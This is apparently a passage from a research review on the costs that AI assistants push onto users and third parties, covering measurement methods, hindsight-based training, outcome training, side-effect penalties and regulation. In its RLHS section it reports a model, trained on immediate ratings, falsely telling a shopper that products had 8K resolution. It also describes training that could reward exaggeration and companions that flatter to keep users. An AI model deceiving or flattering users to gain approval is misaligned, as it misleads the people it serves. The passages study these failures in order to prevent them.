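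More than 1,000 American college students first stated the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their own account for four weeks. They then stated a price for deactivating it if the other participants at their university had been asked to do the same. Finally, they said whether they would need to be paid, or would pay, to have all the participants' accounts deactivated, including their own. The researchers compared each stated price with a random offer, a method that meant students gained nothing by exaggerating. They also told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

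| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | Need to receive $55 | Need to receive $47 |
| The user quits after others have been asked to | Need to receive $39 | Need to receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A standard economic analysis would use only the top row, which implies that TikTok makes its users better off. The bottom row suggests that it makes the average user worse off. In the study's framework, the difference between the rows is the cost of being left out while everyone else uses the product, or $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone quit. People who never used TikTok disliked it too, since including them raised the average payment for switching it off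 to $43, according to the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at Brookings.

One objection is that people might say they want to abolish any popular technology, so the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps. People would still have needed a substantial payment to have everyone give those up. A more serious problem is that only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually dissatisfied with social media. Students also thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen, but those who considered it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

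The prices also include only the harms people know about. A programmer who hasn't noticed that her skills are fading will leave that loss out of her price, and no user's price includes harm to strangers. The method is most useful for detecting social pressure, which people feel directly.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), a study of almost 2,000 parents of teenagers, is the closest application to AI. Parents stated how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child's education if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. Their offers rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers, and were more than 60% higher at the 80% level than at the 20% level. *AI for homework* (ECONtribute, 2026) reports that about a fifth of parents gave fear of their child falling behind as a reason.

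The researchers told some parents about the fall in unaided mathematics scores that Bastani and colleagues had found. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but offered almost as much for the subscription as other parents did. Of those told about the fall, 57% would prefer a world where no students used AI, compared with 44% of parents who had heard only about benefits. Many parents would pay for their own child to use AI even though they would prefer that no students used it.

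This looks like a trap, but the study did not ask parents what they would pay for all students to stop, so it can't show how large the trap is or whether the average family is caught in it. People can say they would prefer a world without AI without giving up any money for it. Economists have also asked American adults how much they would accept to give up generative AI for a month, but that too measures only the price of quitting alone. The full method would suit the freelancers in the sixth section, who might each demand a large payment to stop using AI for their proposals but be glad if all their competitors stopped too.

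### Measuring variety and contributions

Some costs are visible only across many people's work. Researchers look for a loss of variety by comparing work produced with and without AI. They measure how similar the items are, how many distinct ideas they contain, or how often people make the same mistake. They look for a loss of shared knowledge by counting new questions, answers, corrections and contributors on public sites, then comparing the totals with a forecast or with sites less affected by AI.

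Both measures mean little without a suitable comparison. A count of contributions can also mislead, because it can rise when people publish more worthless text and fall when they stop asking questions that already have good answers. Researchers therefore need to sample the contributions and judge whether they helped anyone.

Finding people who don't use AI is also becoming difficult. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) identifies AI-assisted researchers by telltale words in their papers. The method misses people who edit those words out and wrongly flags some who never used AI. In an invented example, suppose the method flags 60 of 100 users and 10 of 100 non-users. Then 86% of the flagged group and 31% of the unflagged group would be users, so a true difference of 10 points between users and non-users would appear as only about 5.5. The paper also notes that non-users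 may be affected by co-authors who use AI, which could make the effect look smaller still.

### Searching usage logs

Developers hold records of millions of conversations, which can reveal patterns too rare to show up in an experiment. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, described in the third section, searched such records. A small AI model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated several risks in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also wrote a description of each conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions so that a model could summarise each group without revealing anyone's personal details.

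The researchers checked the models against human ratings. The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, and more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. Allowing a one-level difference is fairly loose. If a person rates a conversation mild and the model rates it moderate, the rating counts as a success, but the error moves the conversation into the "moderate or severe" category that some of the study's main comparisons depend on.

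False alarms are a bigger problem when the harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 contains a severe problem, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 correctly and about 100 wrongly. The reported rate would be nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. Checking a random sample of them by hand would reveal this, although privacy rules can make that difficult.

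Logs also stop when the user closes the chat. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it or otherwise been affected by it. In 0.018%, they found signs that the user had taken an action they regretted. They consider these figures lower bounds, because most people who regret a decision don't return to tell the assistant. To learn what happened next, a developer would have to contact users who agreed to take part and, where possible, the people they had talked about.

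### Simulated people and groups of agents

Researchers can simulate a society whose characters and rules they supply. They set each character's use of AI, run the simulation many times with different shares of users, and measure the outcome for everyone. This helps them discover how a cost could arise, as in the simulated news service and police patrols in the fifth section. But a simulation can only show the consequences of behaviour that its designers, or the AI models playing the characters, put into it.

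A basic check is whether simulated people understand their situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses AI agents in a game about preventing a shared disaster. Each agent starts with 40 units of money and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group pays in less than 120, there is a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that everyone loses whatever they have left. The researchers asked the agents about these rules in the first, fifth and last rounds, because the choices of an agent that doesn't know the target reveal little about how people cooperate. Even agents that know every rule might behave quite unlike people, so researchers also need to compare simulated choices with real ones, as El and Zou did when they showed their sales pitches to human participants.

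When a system consists of several agents, researchers need to test the whole group, as Shen and colleagues did in the AI Organizations experiments. A good result for one team may not apply to a team with different roles, instructions or models.

The timing of a test can matter as much as the make-up of the group. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model to maximise rewards for a group and tested a small version at several stages of training. Copies of the model played a public goods game, in which each player chooses how much of its money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Average contributions were 49% after 50 training steps, 81% after 100, 31% after 150 and 51% after 200. A developer who tested the model only at steps 50 and 200 would have found almost no change. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, so a test with punishment would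 not have shown the decline either.

### Attribution, rare harms and missing baselines

Measuring a change well doesn't show that AI caused it. Denton and colleagues point out that people use AI alongside many other personal and social influences, so it is hard to trace a delayed outcome to a particular feature of a model. Random assignment solves this problem where it is possible. Otherwise, researchers can look for a detailed pattern that other causes would be unlikely to produce, such as the contrast Rismanchian and colleagues found between supervised and unsupervised mathematics tests.

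Detecting a rare harm takes a very large experiment. Suppose a serious crisis affects one person in 10,000 each year, and an assistant raises that to 1.5 in 10,000 (the figures are invented). Researchers would need about 780,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 25,000 extra crises a year. Developers are among the few organisations with enough users for such a study, but they would need medical or other outside records to know who had a crisis. An experiment on people already known to be vulnerable could be much smaller, but would raise harder ethical questions.

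Missing baselines will probably become more common. In the study of parents, about 92% of parents and 93% of teenagers had already been exposed to AI tools. Researchers starting an experiment now can compare more AI with less, or one design with another, but they can rarely find people whose habits, friends and teachers AI hasn't affected. Older records can help where they exist. Hospitals, for example, knew how often endoscopists found growths before AI arrived, but few employers know how well their staff could write unaided five years ago. Testing skills before introducing a new tool takes little effort and provides a baseline that can't be measured later.

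Researchers who search hard enough for exported costs will also find some that do not exist. If an assistant has no effect at all and a study tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. A critic could also count either a rise or a fall in usage as a cost, by describing a rise as dependence and a fall as disengagement. Researchers can reduce these risks by announcing in advance which outcome should change, in which direction and by when, and by looking equally hard for benefits to outsiders. Chen and colleagues registered their experiment before running it, and it could have found that the chatbot's effects on outsiders were good.

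### What would count against an exported cost

A claim about an exported cost should imply a testable prediction. If AI use harms non-users, non-users should do worse in communities with many users than in communities with few. If an assistant erodes skill, long-term users should do worse without it than similar people who haven't used it. If a product is a collective trap, many of its users should be willing to pay for everyone to quit. Navigation apps did not meet that last condition, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no detectable loss of skill among its doctors.

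Failing to detect a cost is weak evidence that none exists, unless the study could have detected one. Liu and colleagues applied their methods to an experiment in Malawi that offered cash transfers to different proportions of schoolgirls in different areas. They found no significant evidence of effects on girls who weren't offered the money, but they could easily have missed modest effects because there were few areas in each group.

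A better approach is to decide beforehand how large a harm would matter, then check whether the study rules it out. Suppose researchers decide that a loss of one point among non-users in the town with 80% use would be too small to worry about. If the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.5 to +0.8 points, they have good evidence against an important average harm. An interval from −6 to +5 would also be "not significant", but it is compatible with a large loss. A convincing negative result also requires enough use, over a long enough period, for the cost to appear. It is evidence only against the cost that researchers measured, since non-users' incomes could hold steady while the variety of their ideas shrank.

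### What developers and official bodies measure

Developers describe their tests in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. A system card normally appears on the day of release, so it can't include evidence of how months of public use of that model affected people. That evidence has to come from earlier models or later studies.

Some developers do take part in such studies. Anthropic has analysed its logs, and several OpenAI researchers co-authored Fang and colleagues' randomised experiment on extended chatbot use, one of the longitudinal studies in Denton and colleagues' review. Official bodies have begun similar work. The review also cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it doesn't improve their well-being, so measuring only whether they followed the advice would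 have made it look successful.

Denton and colleagues at Google Research and Google DeepMind argue that findings like these seldom influence how developers build models. The established methods, such as diaries and repeated surveys of the same people, are hard to run at scale, and their results usually arrive after a model's development is over. These studies also collect their data only from users or their conversations. A follow-up survey of the man in the Christmas quarrel might reveal that he had come to regret not apologising, but finding out how the quarrel affected his sister-in-law would require asking her.

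## Ways to bring the costs back into the objective

Once developers discover an exported cost, they can change what they train the system to achieve or limit the actions it may take to achieve it. Governments can make developers and users bear more of the costs they cause.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Someone who rates shopping advice right away has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) removes that influence by showing evaluators the likely consequences before they rate the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so the method simulates them. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a choice. A language model predicts what happens next, and an evaluator rates the conversation using that prediction. Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF.

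The method replaces one estimate of the user's welfare with another:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts.

An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value if the model of the world doesn't take the assistant's claims as input.

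Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop, where the assistant could see product details that the customer couldn't. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. An AI judge supplied all the training feedback. When it rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while customers' scores fell below zero. One model trained this way told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when none did.

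The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average customer score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models' immediate ratings were almost the same, although customers of the first model would have done better on average by buying nothing. Hindsight training also made the immediate ratings more informative, since they rose with customers' scores for the second model but had no detectable link to them for the first.

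These effects are large but mostly concern rating errors, since the response already contained the false claim about resolution. The experiment is weaker evidence about accurate answers that do harm later, such as a correct solution that deprives a student of practice. It also measured outcomes only for the customer. Customers who bought nothing received no new information, so they couldn't discover that the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

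Simulated hindsight also depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose comforting a user is worth 2 points more than candour now but carries a 30% chance of a 10-point loss later (the figures are invented). Candour is then better by 1 point on average. If the simulator puts the chance at 10%, comfort will appear better by 1 point instead. The assistant can't cause this error by persuasion, but training on the simulator's output will still teach it to favour comfort. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

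### Outcomes instead of approval

Developers could also measure the results of an AI's advice instead of asking people whether they approve of it. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that developers should judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds, and advice about a quarrel by whether the relationship recovers. They would choose the measure in advance and, where they can't observe the outcome, use something that correlates with it.

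Their main reason is that flattery can't change an outcome. In forecasting, for example, a *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest probability. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and the penalty is the squared error, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30. An overconfident forecast might impress a human rater, but this rule gives it a worse expected score.

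A system can still change an outcome in ways that help nobody, as when the bank in the fifth section made its predictions more accurate by pushing borrowers into default. Choosing the outcome is also difficult, since educational advice might aim at higher earnings or at independence. Kazeev and Phan use the user's own goal as the outcome. That limits the developer's power over the user, but it ignores effects on other people. The planning letter, for example, would get the highest score because the council refused permission, as the user wanted.

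Training on outcomes can reward lying. If a patient is more likely to take a medicine after hearing an exaggerated account of its benefits, a system trained to maximise health will learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan call this the *paternalism loophole*. They would close it by making honesty a constraint, so that no improvement in health could justify a lie. The system would do the task as well as it could while staying accurate, honest and within the law, and would refuse if it could not do so.

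The proposal would allow a system to choose its emphasis, as an honest doctor does, but not to leave out information strategically. It is hard to distinguish the two. The proposed test compares the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities, which could expose a false claim but might miss a one-sided selection of true ones. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

### What happened when recommenders lengthened their horizon

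Lengthening a metric's time horizon may not be enough if it still measures the same kind of thing. Denton and colleagues explain that when recommender platforms moved from clicks to long-term retention, they still defined value by behaviour that suited the platform.

Retention can be equally high whether people return because a service helps them or because they depend on it. Suppose 100 lonely people try a candid AI companion and another 100 try a flattering one. The candid version helps 40 of its users make friends and stop using it, so 60 remain after a year. The flattering version scores better because it keeps 80, and its lead would grow in a longer trial if its users continued to find it hard to leave.

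Some platforms have tried asking users about their well-being or nudging them towards healthier habits. Surveys are an improvement because they let users report being unhappy with a service they use every day, but they leave out people who don't use it. Denton and colleagues still describe optimising for long-term well-being as an unsolved problem.

### Revising the proxy

Designers could instead keep a simple proxy and change it as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in the model from the second section. At each review, the designers choose the attributes for the proxy where a little more of the limited resource adds the most utility. As long as the system wastes nothing and stays close to its starting point, any increase in the proxy also increases utility.

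In the recommender example, advertising revenue and engagement quality are the right choices only until (5, 5, 5, 5), so the designers need to intervene there. The guarantee therefore depends on how fast the recommender moves between reviews. If it covers the whole path between two reviews, diversity and community well-being will have fallen to zero before the designers return.

Another remedy in the model is to stop the system from changing any attribute outside the proxy. If the recommender starts at (2, 2, 2, 2), with most of the resource unused, this rule stops it at a utility of 17.6, before it reduces the other two attributes. But if it starts at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), the resource is already fully used, so the rule prevents any improvement.

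Combining the two remedies gives the best result. The designers let the system trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one while the others stay fixed, then repeat the process. From (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), trading diversity for revenue gives (5, 2, 5, 6.78), with a utility of 18.8. Trading well-being for engagement quality then gives (5, 5, 5, 5), with the maximum utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this procedure always converges to the best possible state.

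To correct an objective through regular reviews, designers must know at each review how much of each attribute there is and how much it matters. Exported costs are difficult to correct this way because the designers lack that knowledge. If a skill takes a year to fade and the designers revise the objective every three months, three revisions will pass before the loss is clear.

### Penalising side effects

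A general penalty for changing the world might protect things that nobody thought to list. In its simplest form,

reward = task reward − β × (options lost, compared with a baseline),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures lost options by how much harder it becomes to reach other possible states of the world. A robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it pays a penalty even if its instructions never mentioned the vase.

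The penalty's effect depends on the baseline against which it measures change. If the robot must keep the world as it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing things. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, it may have a reason to undo its own good work. The paper therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoided these problems in preliminary experiments. But doing nothing can also cause harm, and the penalty ignores any damage that would happen under inaction. For a driving system, following the road would be a more sensible baseline. The paper found no general way to define such a baseline.

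In an open society, people may not agree on what would have happened otherwise. The refusal of the flats is a large side effect if the resident would have sent no letter without the assistant, but the assistant changed almost nothing if the resident would have written an equally good letter by hand. The penalty also counts every lost option as a loss, whether or not anyone valued it. The paper suggests giving more weight to the states that people value, but then somebody has to specify those states, which the penalty was meant to avoid. Großmann accepts that such penalties can reduce side effects in controlled settings but considers them much harder to apply in open social environments.

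### Liability, taxes and legal duties

A developer that profits by shifting harm onto others has little reason to adopt any of these methods, and one that adopts them alone may lose customers. Kazeev and Phan concede that users will switch from an assistant that scolds them to one that doesn't. A standard that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage. For example, regulators could require developers of AI tutors to report how well students perform without the tutor.

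Operators may not know about the harm they cause, and may prefer not to find out. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose AI impact assessments, modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require before someone builds a highway or a pipeline. AI assessments could be compulsory for systems that receive public money or have broad effects on society.

Taxes suit activities that are useful in moderation. In the planning office example, sending four letters instead of one gained each side 3.6 hours of attention, or 1.2 hours per extra letter. If the first letter were free and the tax on each extra one were more than the value of 1.2 hours of attention, both sides would do better to send one. Each would then receive 10 hours instead of 7, and someone with a single appeal would pay nothing. Few exported costs are as easy to count and tax as letters. For example, a government can't tax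 a question that nobody posted on a public forum.

Korinek and Balwit also suggest giving harmed people the right to sue. This works best when victims can identify the harm and its cause. The people who would have rented the flats can identify neither, and nobody will go to court over a loss of one dollar, even if ten million people each lose one. Liability can also distort behaviour when it covers only some harms, as may have happened with the hospital chatbot that warned against drugs but readily recommended tests.

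Some European laws address diffuse harms more directly. The Digital Services Act (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks, including serious harm to users' well-being and negative effects on public debate. The AI Act (2024) places a related duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, but only where the risk is specific to those models' advanced capabilities. A gradual loss of skill or variety might not qualify, since simpler assistants can cause that too. Kazeev and Phan note that the Act does not require AI systems to reproduce users' preferences, so developers are free to pursue other targets.

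Korinek and Balwit argue that society should impose some norms on AI systems themselves, as well as on the companies that run them. This can make enforcement easier. For example, checking one lending algorithm for bias is simpler than checking the decisions of hundreds of loan officers.

### Who may overrule a user?

Many of these remedies would sometimes give users less of what they ask for. Kazeev and Phan defend this on the grounds that people say they value honesty and accuracy, even though in the moment they often give better ratings to flattery. A developer that held an assistant to those standards would be serving its users' own aspirations.

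The objection is that somebody has to decide what those aspirations are. Korinek and Balwit warn that even an altruist becomes a dictator if they act on a mistaken view of what society wants, and that the risk is greatest when no democratic process can correct them. A private developer also has money at stake. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that current training already follows the preferences of whichever raters a company happened to hire. This is a good argument against treating ratings as a democratic mandate, but it doesn't give developers a mandate either. Denton and colleagues ask developers at least to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values.

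Whether an assistant should overrule a user depends on who would be harmed. An adult can reasonably choose to delegate spreadsheet formulas knowing that their own skills will weaken, so the assistant should mention the risk and then help. Overruling is easier to justify when the user is a child, or can't see the harm because the assistant has confirmed a false belief. People can also restrict themselves in advance, as a student does by choosing a tutor that withholds answers.

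The charge of paternalism doesn't apply when the harm falls on somebody other than the user. The man in the Christmas quarrel can accept a risk to his own friendships, but he can't accept one on behalf of his sister-in-law. An assistant that raises her point of view is being fair to her, whether or not he benefits. How far it should go beyond that depends on what she is entitled to, and his preferences don't determine that.

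### Are these costs misalignment?

Korinek and Balwit count a harmful externality as a failure of social alignment only when a system acts against a choice that society broadly agrees on. Their definition does not settle cases where society is divided, as it may be over the flats.

Großmann would keep harmful outcomes separate from misalignment. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. As far as anyone knew then, the system would have done what people wanted. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging the system by outcomes would mean reclassifying it as misaligned. Courts avoid this kind of hindsight in negligence cases by considering what a person could have known when they acted. Großmann would similarly test a system against a target fixed beforehand. Otherwise, people could describe almost any bad result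 as "unintended", and a claim of misalignment would be impossible to refute.

Großmann still wants society to address the harm, through continuous monitoring of AI's effects, identifiable people who answer for what they deploy, and institutions that can adapt. His view is close to that of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom he cites as treating AI as a "normal technology" whose effects people and institutions mediate. He agrees with them but adds that institutions also change in response to AI, which can create new risks, as when an office makes its forms more complicated to deter AI-written letters.

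Whether a social cost is called misalignment or an institutional problem affects who is expected to act. Calling every such cost misalignment suggests that developers could train it away, even when a council or a school is better placed to respond. But developers may be excused from harms that only they can see in their usage data if those harms are called institutional problems. In practice, the two positions overlap. Korinek and Balwit rely heavily on laws and social norms, and a target set in advance can include any cost already known. In 2023, a developer might not have foreseen that validation would make people less willing to apologise, but it can now test new models for that effect because of the experiments on social sycophancy.

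### Every wider metric has a boundary

A metric can cover the user's next year and still omit the user's family, or cover a whole town and omit the next one. Korinek and Balwit describe the same problem at larger scales, where a system can serve everyone in a company while harming people outside it, and countries pursuing their own interests can endanger one another in a military competition. Großmann concludes that alignment has to be established again at each level, because success at one level does not carry over to the next.

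Widening a metric can still help a great deal. If the recommender's designers add content diversity to the original proxy of revenue and engagement quality, utility after full optimisation is 17.3 instead of 14.1. But community well-being, the one attribute still missing from the proxy, falls to zero, and utility ends slightly below its starting value of 17.6.
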